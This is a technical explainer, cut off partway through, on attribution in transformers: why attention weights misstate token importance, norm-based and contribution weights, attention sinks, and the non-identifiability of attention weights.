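# Local and global attribution methods in transformers, and what attention weights leave out

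## What an attribution method traces through a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a result, such as a label for the whole text or a score for each token that might come next. An attribution method puts a number on how much each of several things mattered to that result. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they credit input features, training examples or components inside the model. For a language model, the input features are the tokens, so an input attribution is a list with one number per token, which people often display as shading over the text.

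Attention weights seem to provide one such list without extra computation, since a transformer already calculates them as it runs. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position in the text draws on another. Whether shading the text by these weights is meaningful depends on what the weights multiply and what else the model computes before it produces the output.

### One layer, in order

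The model first replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. Each layer then updates these vectors, one per position. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden vector $x_i^l$. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and much attribution research still uses, has 12 layers in its base version, with 12 attention heads per layer and 768 numbers in each hidden vector. The steps below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and leave out normalization for now.

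An attention head multiplies each hidden vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per position (64 numbers each in BERT): a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with every key and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key. It puts the resulting scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales them to sum to 1:

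$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

These $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises to 2, the first weight falls to 0.42, though nothing about the first token has changed.

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. An attention weight is therefore a multiplier on a vector, and it carries no information about how large that vector is or what it contains. Another learned matrix, $W_O$, brings the sum back to full width. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, adds the total to the hidden vector that came in, and then does much the same with a feed-forward block (FFN):

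$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^h W_O^h, \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The two additions are the residual connections. They let a position keep its earlier content even if every head in the layer gives that position no attention. The feed-forward block has two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them (newer models often add a gate), and it works on each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through the attention heads, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains for current decoder models.

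Normalization keeps a vector's entries in a workable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned factors, though some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. The original BERT normalizes after each residual addition, while current models normalize before each block, as in the layer equations of *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). Both placements complicate attribution because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so if one token's part of the vector grows, every other token's part shrinks.

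BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to every other position. In a decoder-only language model such as GPT-2, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In "the bank of the river", the hidden vector at "bank" can include information from "river" in BERT but not in GPT-2. A decoder's first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1, while every later position can also attend to it. A BERT classifier computes its label from the final hidden vector of a special marker at the start of the text. A decoder multiplies the final hidden vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

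With the layers stacked, a token has many routes to the output. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a model of just two layers, each reduced to one head that multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, $A$ or $B$. An embedding $x$ then comes out as

$$x + xA + xB + xAB,$$

one term for the route that bypasses both heads, one for each head alone and one for the two in sequence. Every further block doubles the count. BERT's 24 blocks give about 17 million routes, before counting the choice of head and position, and the nonlinear blocks mean that the result no longer splits into a neat sum.

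### Target, origin and paths

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution for neural networks in general as finding how much each input feature contributes to a chosen output neuron. Much of what people want to explain in a transformer is in its intermediate layers, so a method has to specify the target to explain, the origin to trace contributions from, and the paths between them.

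The target is what the method explains, such as the output of one head at one position, a hidden vector, or an output score like the logit of the predicted token. Even a small change to the target can change the attribution. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive attributions, whose target is the difference between two tokens' logits. These address why the model preferred one word to another, so an input word that raises both logits equally gets no credit. If the target is a vector, the method also needs a rule for reducing it to one number, usually the vector's length.

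The origin is what the method traces the target back to, either the hidden vectors that enter the layer or the original tokens. The two differ because earlier layers mix information from several tokens into each hidden vector.

Attribution methods probably differ most in the paths they trace. A token can act through a head by supplying content in its value vector, or by changing the attention weights through queries and keys. A method may follow both paths, or it may hold the attention weights fixed and follow only the content. It may also treat the divisor in the normalization as a constant, so that the contributions add up, and it may ignore the feed-forward blocks. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) follows queries, keys and values, and gives each a third of the credit. It holds the divisor constant and drops the bias terms, which are learned constants that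 a block adds whatever its input. The results were stable under the alternatives tested, but the equal split is still a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a score has meaning only relative to them.

Local attribution divides the output of a layer or a head (the target) among that component's own inputs (the origin). Global attribution takes the original tokens as the origin and traces their contribution through all the layers up to the target. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) distinguished the two in *Telling BERT's Full Story* and measured both with the same gradient-based score, keeping a head's output as the target and changing only the origin. They compared each set of scores with the head's attention weights, for all 144 heads of BERT on 1,800 short examples.

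Many studies of attribution report rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for opposite orders. It ignores the size of the scores, so two lists can correlate perfectly even if one puts nine tenths of the weight on a single token and the other spreads it almost evenly.

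When the scores were computed with respect to the head's own inputs, they ranked positions almost exactly as the attention weights did, and only four heads had a correlation below 0.9. When they were computed with respect to the original tokens, agreement fell with depth, and the median head's correlation was below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in the last layer. So at least by this one gradient method, attention weights describe the text rather badly, although they describe a head's inputs rather well. Another method could well give different numbers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was under 0.5.

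Most writing on explainability uses "local" and "global" differently from Pascual and colleagues. There, a local explanation covers one prediction, while a global one describes the model's behaviour in general. Sarpong and Commey's title uses "local" in this common sense. A score traced from the output through every layer to the tokens of one sentence is global in Pascual and colleagues' sense but local in the common one. Ancona and colleagues use the terms in a third way, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts. In this usage, local attributions describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, and global ones describe the effect of a feature's presence compared with some baseline.

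### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

The distinction Ancona and colleagues draw between local and global attribution is real, whatever it is called. They illustrate it with two investments that grow over ten years into a total of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. A saver puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. An extra dollar would have added 10 dollars to the total if put in the second investment and only 1.05 if put in the first, but the first still produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

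We can extend their example with a relative who has promised to top up the total to 110,000 if it falls short. If either investment is removed, the saver still ends up with 110,000, which is 5,000 less than before.

| | Effect of one extra dollar (sensitivity) | Part of the total it supplied (contribution) | Loss if it were gone (reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment (100,000) | 1.05 | 105,000 | 5,000 |
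| Second investment (1,000) | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The second investment has the higher sensitivity, the first has the higher contribution, and the two have equal reliance. Without the relative's promise, the model would be linear and contribution would equal reliance, so confusing the two would do no harm.

Transformers are not linear, and Ferrando and colleagues report that when researchers switch off one component, later components sometimes compensate. A component can also contribute a great deal without doing anything specific to the task being studied. Chen and colleagues, whose method measures contribution, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that the model should complete with whichever of two names has occurred only once. Components in the earliest layer got high credit, but they got about the same credit on control prompts in which no name repeats, so it had little to do with the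 task. Most of the components that earlier intervention experiments had shown to matter for the task appeared far less often among the credited ones on the control prompts.

Gradients measure sensitivity, while methods that split a vector or a score into parts measure contribution. Pascual and colleagues call their score a contribution, but it is the normalized length of a gradient, so it measures sensitivity. Measuring reliance requires running the model a second time with something removed or replaced. The result depends partly on the replacement, since a sentence with a part missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

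### A hate-speech classifier that attends to neutral words

Pascual and colleagues open with an imagined case in which a transformer correctly labels an online comment as hate speech, but its attention falls mostly on neutral or even positive words. A reader might conclude that the model did not understand the comment and got the answer by luck or by exploiting a statistical quirk in the data.

Real classifiers produce such patterns. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on about 20,000 posts. In many of these, human annotators had marked the words that justify the label. One post reads "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". In the one head they inspected, attention from the marker at the start was highest on "you" (0.286), "go" (0.160) and "back" (0.120),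 whereas the annotators had marked "hate" and "all".

The weights show that this head, in layer 8, gave more than a quarter of its weight to the value vector at the position of "you". They don't show how much the word "you" or the word "hate" mattered to the output. The hidden vector at "you" had already been through at least seven layers and could hold information from much of the rest of the sentence. The layer also has eleven other heads, and more layers follow it. The head may still have given weight to the right words, since "go back to where you came from" is hostile as a phrase even though no single word in it is. The same weights could come from a model that relies on the insult, on "immigrants", or on a quirk of the data.

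Attention on the words that annotators chose is also weak evidence that the model relies on them. Eilertsen and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty that pulled this head's attention onto those words. At the strongest setting, the overlap with the annotators' words rose from 0.122 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, while classification quality hardly changed. At the milder setting they preferred, deleting the words the model highlighted lowered its performance by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for the same test on ordinary BERT. The highlighted words on their own did support the prediction somewhat better than before. The retrained attention clearly matches the annotators' choices more closely, and the researchers count the result as a gain in explainability, but the deletion figures give no sign that the model had come to depend more on the words it highlights.

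A model can put little attention on a sensitive word and still use it. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers, including BERT, to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with a penalty for attending to gender words. In the simplest model, the share of attention on gender words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, while accuracy only went from 96.3% to 96.2%. Accuracy was 93.8% when the gender words were removed from the data, so the penalized model was evidently still using them.

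Finding out what a classifier relies on requires changing its input words. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested hate-speech detection with BERT and with Qwen3-4B, a decoder-only model. They swapped words for one race, gender or religion for words for another and measured how much the probability of the predicted label changed. Then they checked which attribution methods gave the identity words high scores in exactly the cases where the change was large. For BERT, removing the word and running the model again worked best, which is unsurprising because removing a word is similar to swapping it. For Qwen3-4B, the lengths of gradients worked best. Attention weights were not among the best methods for either model, though they did better than some signed gradient scores. After Wang and colleagues trained BERT to put less attention on identity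 words, attention-based scores became much worse at identifying the biased predictions that remained, but removal-based scores did not.

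## How much an attended token contributes to a head's output

The head that Eilertsen and colleagues inspected gave the position of "you" an attention weight of 0.286, but that position's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length and direction of its value vector.

### Weights times transformed vectors

Multiplying each value vector by $W_O$ before adding them up gives the same result as multiplying their sum, so the vector $y_i$ that one head adds at position $i$ is

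$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j a_{ij} f_j, \qquad f_j = v_j W_O.$$

The transformed vector $f_j$ is the same for every position that attends to $j$, and only the weight $a_{ij}$ changes. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring each position by the norm, or length, of the vector it adds, $\|a_{ij} f_j\|$. They called this norm-based analysis. If all the transformed vectors in a head were equally long, this score would rank positions exactly as the attention weights do.

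The transformed vectors are not equally long. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of the lengths within a BERT head averaged 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. More importantly, for some types of token, the vector tended to be shorter when the attention weight was larger. BERT's input contains separator markers between passages, and Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these markers receive very large attention weights, although changing the weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector. The correlation was −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for ordinary words. When they multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, they found that the markers and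 punctuation that dominate BERT's attention maps contributed little.

BERT reduces the contribution of common words like "the" mainly by shortening their transformed vectors, which a map of attention weights can't show. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

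In translation, attention weights and norms can be compared with human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or norm. In the best layer of their translation model, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard word-alignment program. The gain is modest given the variation between training runs, and a correct alignment doesn't prove that the model relied on the matched word.

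The missing factor also largely explains why Pascual and colleagues found that gradient scores ranked a head's inputs almost exactly as attention weights did. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of $a_{ij} f_j$ with respect to the hidden vector at $j$ is $a_{ij}$ times the matrix $W_V W_O$, where $W_V$ produces the value vectors. That matrix is the same for every position, so the size of the derivative ranks positions by attention weight, whatever their vectors contain. Kobayashi and colleagues make essentially this objection. Pascual and colleagues' gradients also ran through the queries and keys, but much of the near-perfect agreement probably follows from how the score is defined.

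### Direction as well as length

Long vectors can cancel each other out, and a norm has no sign. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot a_{ij} f_j}{\|y_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\|f_j\|}{\|y_i\|} \times \cos(y_i, f_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the transformed vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contributions of all positions sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to the output:

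$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot \sum_j a_{ij} f_j}{\|y_i\|^2} = \frac{y_i \cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} = 1$$

Each contribution is a share of the output, but a share can be negative or larger than 1. Suppose a head attends to three tokens and the transformed vectors have one dimension. If the output is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.37$, the second token's share is about 1.08 and the third's is about −0.27.

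| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weighted value | Share of summed lengths | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.27 |

The first token gets 70% of the attention but contributes less than a fifth of the head's output. The second token contributes more than 100% of the output, which is possible because the third token's contribution is negative.

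In one dimension, the cosine is always 1 or −1, so the norms and the sizes of the contributions rank the tokens identically. In a real model, a long vector can be perpendicular to the output and get a contribution of 0. It may still matter, because the parts of the vectors perpendicular to the output must sum to zero, and removing this vector would change the output's direction. Contributions also become hard to interpret when a head's vectors nearly cancel. If the third value were −4, the output would be 0.07 and the contributions would be 1, 5.7 and −5.7. Vectors can even offset one another so that different attention weights give the same output.

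Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that compares each weighted vector with the summed output of all the heads in the layer. These contributions sum to 1 across all heads and positions, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small share at every position. Using this version on LLaMA-3.1-8B, they checked how well simpler measures predict the contributions of tokens after the first. Attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance, weights times relative length 58%, and weights times cosine 83%. The three factors together explain all of the variance by definition, so these figures reflect how much each factor varies and are not evidence that contribution is the right thing to measure.

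### Removing tokens by score

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Deepseek-7B, using passages of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In each head, they scored a token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the highest-scoring transformed vectors in each layer to zero, let the change carry through to the layers above, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. They did the same with the lowest-scoring vectors. If a score is good, perplexity should rise quickly when the highest-scoring vectors are zeroed and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are.

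They compared four scores:

- the attention weight
- the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's attention output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight

In their plotted curves, the contribution weight performed best and the plain attention weight worst, though they don't list the perplexities. Dividing by the output length made little difference, while adding the cosine helped most. The order was much the same on both datasets, apart from a deviation in the attention curve for Deepseek-7B on the web text. When they ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of layer by layer, the order held in most conditions, with a smaller gap. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tests for longer when they removed tokens with low contribution weights than when they removed tokens with low attention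 weights.

This is decent evidence that direction matters, but the test closely resembles the measure it is checking. Setting a transformed vector to zero removes exactly the content whose length and direction the contribution weight describes. It leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, so it is not the same as deleting a word from the input. Because the score was an absolute value, we also can't tell from this test whether negative contributions mean what they seem to mean.

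A bigger qualification is that Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected attention sinks from removal. These tokens draw a lot of attention but contribute little content, and the study identified them by a cosine above 0.95 with the marker at the start of the text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone reasoned that removing sinks does disproportionate damage and would confuse a test of which meaningful words matter. When they lifted the protection in an appendix, removing the top tokens by attention weight made the models collapse immediately, while removing the top tokens by contribution weight degraded them more smoothly.

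They take the collapse as proof that attention weights overrate structural tokens. By their own criterion, though, faster damage means a better score, so attention weights did better. The models depended on these tokens even though the tokens carry little meaning. Qwen3-8B also depended on such tokens. It has several sinks, which most of the scores rated as unimportant, and perplexity rose early when they were removed along with the other low-scoring tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports such extra sinks in several Qwen families, but not in all the models it examined. Contribution weights seem to be the better guide to which content a model uses, but they underrate tokens that matter for reasons other than their content.

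### How attention sinks arise

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives more attention than its content warrants. BERT's separator tokens fit this definition. In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the token in the first position.

The common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training small Llama-style models from scratch. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. With the usual softmax, 18% of heads had one. When they replaced softmax with a function that scores each position independently, with no fixed total, the figure fell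 to 0.4%. When they rescaled those scores to sum to 1, it rose to 30%, so the fixed total is at least part of the cause. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the independent scores cut the figure from 45% to about 2%, and the model predicted text almost as well.

The first token attracts attention through its key. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that this key is short but points in much the same direction as other tokens' queries, which makes the dot products large. The token's value vector is also short. The first token's meaning hardly matters, since 91% of the model's heads still had a sink when the input was random tokens, compared with 99% on ordinary text. Gu and colleagues also gave each head of a small model an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key and the model predicted text just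 as well, so heads can evidently put most of their attention on a position that adds nothing to their output.

Sinks are stronger in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads whose average weight on the first token was at least 0.8. It was 46% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. On a typical prompt, the largest model put almost 80% of its attention on the first token.

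The first token contributes much less to a head's output than its attention weight would suggest. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average attention weight of 0.708 and an average contribution of 0.142. They list the same numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error, but the 1-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with 0.632 and 0.243. Shading a text by average attention would therefore overstate the importance of the first token's content. Attention rollout carries the inflated weights forward because it multiplies attention matrices across layers.

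Many recent models have mechanisms that reduce sinks, and these change what an attention weight means. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned number $b$ for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}) + \exp(b)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax. The weights on the actual tokens now sum to less than 1, and the remainder adds nothing to the head's output. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 instead multiply each head's output by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position's hidden vector. Attention weights also leave out this gate, so a head can put all its attention on one token and still add almost nothing to the layer's output.

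Gating can sharply reduce the attention given to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a drop from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model, a result from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters. The learned number in the denominator is less reliable. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it absorbed attention in some heads while the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left it out of their final design. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token still draws substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a number.

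### Do sinks absorb attention or suppress information?

The more common view is that a sink is a passive place to put surplus attention. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the hidden vector. Barbero and colleagues show a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

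Passive doesn't mean irrelevant. Fu and colleagues point out that a sink with a value of zero works like a volume control. If $a_{i1}$ is the weight on the sink, the head's output is

$$y_i = (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \tilde{a}_{ij} f_j,$$

where $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ are the weights that the other tokens would have if the sink were absent. In the example with three tokens, suppose that the first is a sink. Without it, the other weights would be 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would be 1.00. The sink's weight of 0.7 scales this down to 0.30, and its small value then adds 0.07. So if we set the first token's value to zero, the output only falls from 0.37 to 0.30, but if we take the token out of the softmax, it jumps to 1.00. A contribution of 0.19 reflects the first of these effects and misses the second.

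Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the values of sinks matter too, and that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens point partly in a shared direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them. The first token's value vector points partly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2. They suggest that this vector cancels the drift that builds up when a head gives many irrelevant tokens a little attention each. When they shrank it step by step in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, which shouldn't happen if the vector contributed nothing.

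They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all the attention, and they attribute this to the opposing directions. I don't think this adds much evidence that the directions are opposed, because their own formula gives the same result when the sink's vector is at right angles to the others.

 It would take a different experiment to show that the opposition itself does the work.

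Fu and colleagues ran a similar intervention on Qwen3-8B and got a more mixed result. When they set the first token's value to zero only in heads that gave it an average weight above 0.75, the model's average score over nine benchmarks went from 70.36 to 70.38. Doing this in every head lowered the average to 64.10 and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.42 to 50.27. They call this drop negligible, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-8B, although the larger Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average.

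The two sets of results are compatible if the first token's value vector is dispensable in heads where the token is a strong sink but useful in the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the vector in all the heads of the affected layers, so the resulting rise in perplexity may come largely from heads where the first token isn't a strong sink. The rise also doesn't show that the vector is useful for suppression, since shrinking a vector that supplied some helpful constant would raise perplexity too.

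Sinks may also come in more than one kind. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in image models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other positions, while others had vectors of ordinary length and added much the same content everywhere. Setting the short vectors to zero changed little, but blocking attention to those sinks was disruptive, as the volume-control account predicts. For language models, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from a subset with long ones that can dominate a head's output, although both look the same in an attention map.

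### Contributions from hidden vectors, not words

Norms and contribution weights measure each position's share of a head's output better than attention weights do, but they are still local attributions. In the hate-speech classifier, even an exact share for the position of "you" would measure the contribution of the hidden vector at that position, not of the word itself.

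## When different attention weights give the same output

A head's output is a weighted sum, and different weights can produce the same sum. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 1, and so do weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the second token could get anywhere from all of the attention, with weights of (0, 1, 0), to none of it, with weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the rest of the model would receive the same number.

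Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give the same output in real heads once the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

### Why the output does not determine the weights

Let $n$ be the number of tokens that a position can attend to, $T$ the matrix whose rows are their transformed vectors $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and $a$ the row of attention weights, so that the head's output is $y = aT$. If some other row of numbers $\delta$ satisfies $\delta T = 0$, then

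$$(a + \delta)T = aT + \delta T = aT.$$

The proof has to show that such a $\delta$ exists, and that $a + \delta$ can still be a set of attention weights.

Existence depends on the rank of $T$, which is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. $T$ is the product of the hidden vectors, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and a product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. $W_V$ squeezes each hidden vector into a value vector with $d_v$ entries, so

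$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v).$$

A change $\delta$ to a row of attention weights leaves the head's output the same when $\delta T = 0$, where the $n$ rows of $T$ are the transformed vectors. These changes make up the left null space of $T$, whose dimension is $n - \text{rank}(T)$, or at least $n - d_v$. In BERT, the transformed vectors have 768 entries, but those of any one head lie in a space of at most $d_v = 64$ dimensions. With a passage of 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 64 independent directions without affecting the output.

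The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must sum to 0. This constraint removes at most one dimension, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. The proof therefore guarantees alternatives only when $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, which in BERT means at least 66 tokens. The example above has three tokens and one-dimensional values, so one direction remains, (1, −2, 1).

Finally, no weight may be negative. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so there is always some room to move before a weight reaches 0. Along a given direction $\delta$, the largest allowed multiple is

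$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\,\delta_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{|\delta_j|},$$

and every multiple between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ gives another valid set of weights. There are infinitely many of these, but they may all be close to the original. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the other weights are nearly 0 and most directions allow very little movement.

In a decoder, the condition applies to each position separately, because an early position has few tokens to attend to. The heads of Llama 3.1 have value vectors with 128 entries, so the guarantee holds from the 130th token onward, which covers most positions in a long prompt.

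Attention weights still aren't arbitrary, because the model computed one particular set and the alternatives would give different outputs if the input changed. If the second token's value in the example dropped to 0, the output would fall to 0.5 under the first set of weights and to 0.8 under the second. But the proof shows that the weights can't be inferred from the output. Norms and contribution weights have the same problem. Both depend on the attention weights, so the second token's contribution is 0.5 under the first set and 0.2 under the second.

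### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They project $a$ onto the null space and subtract the result, and they call what remains effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Proj}_{\text{null}}(a), \qquad a^{\perp} T = aT.$$

In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers sum to 0.6, and in general some can be negative or greater than 1, so they can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

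Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces the head's output. It is unique, but partly by convention, because the sum of squares is a chosen measure of size. For example, if two tokens have identical transformed vectors and the head attends to only one of them, effective attention splits the weight equally between the two.

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical up to 64 tokens, as the proof requires, and became less correlated as the passages got longer. Raw attention to the separator markers had a large peak in the middle layers, which disappeared with effective attention. A token whose transformed vector is zero always has an effective attention of zero, so the peak probably disappears because the separators' transformed vectors have small norms.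 In one passage, removing the null-space part also brought out a link between "make" and a "them" 48 positions earlier, which refers to the same people as the object of "make". Brunner and colleagues warn against reading much into a single example.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison on BERT models they had trained for five language tasks. They sorted attention maps by visual pattern. On a paraphrase task, vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to the special markers, fell from 31.8% of maps to 13.0%. Blocks, which reflect attention within one of the two sentences, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. Separators and punctuation generally lost weight, but the classification marker at the start of the text did not, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues' example suggested.

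The size of these changes is odd, because sentence pairs in the development set of that paraphrase task average only 58 tokens, and at that length the two kinds of attention should be identical. Sun and Marasović used a maximum length of 128, so they may have included the padding that fills up shorter texts. If so, part of the difference comes from the padding rather than the sentences.

### Which weights a head can produce

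The proof treats any positive numbers that sum to 1 as possible attention weights. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that a head must compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. The scores before the softmax form a matrix with one row per query and one column per key, and its rank can't exceed the number of entries in a key, usually 64.

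In the three-token example, whether the output determines the weights depends on the keys. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, a query of 0.69 gives weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and a query of −0.69 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the head can produce the same output with different weights. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, only a query of 0 gives an output of 1, so the weights must be one third each.

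Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the objection on a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews. They sampled reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long, used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each review, and computed the scores needed to produce them. Every alternative required a score matrix of full rank, which meant a rank of at least 66. The head's score matrix could have a rank of at most 64, so the head could not produce any of the alternatives.

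They built the alternatives from random combinations, however, and a random matrix almost never has a low rank, so the test would probably have missed any reachable alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that weights become more identifiable as keys get smaller, and they still consider ordinary attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. Counting the free numbers does support their position. With the keys fixed, a query has 64 adjustable entries and the output has 64 dimensions to match, so one would usually expect isolated alternatives at most, rather than a continuous range.

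The objection matters if the question is whether this head could have attended differently and had the same effect. But later layers still receive only the sum, and many sets of weights would give the same sum.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before this proof, several researchers had altered attention weights to see whether predictions changed. They mostly used an older design, the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text once in each direction and keeps a hidden vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into a label.

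In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested these two expectations on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

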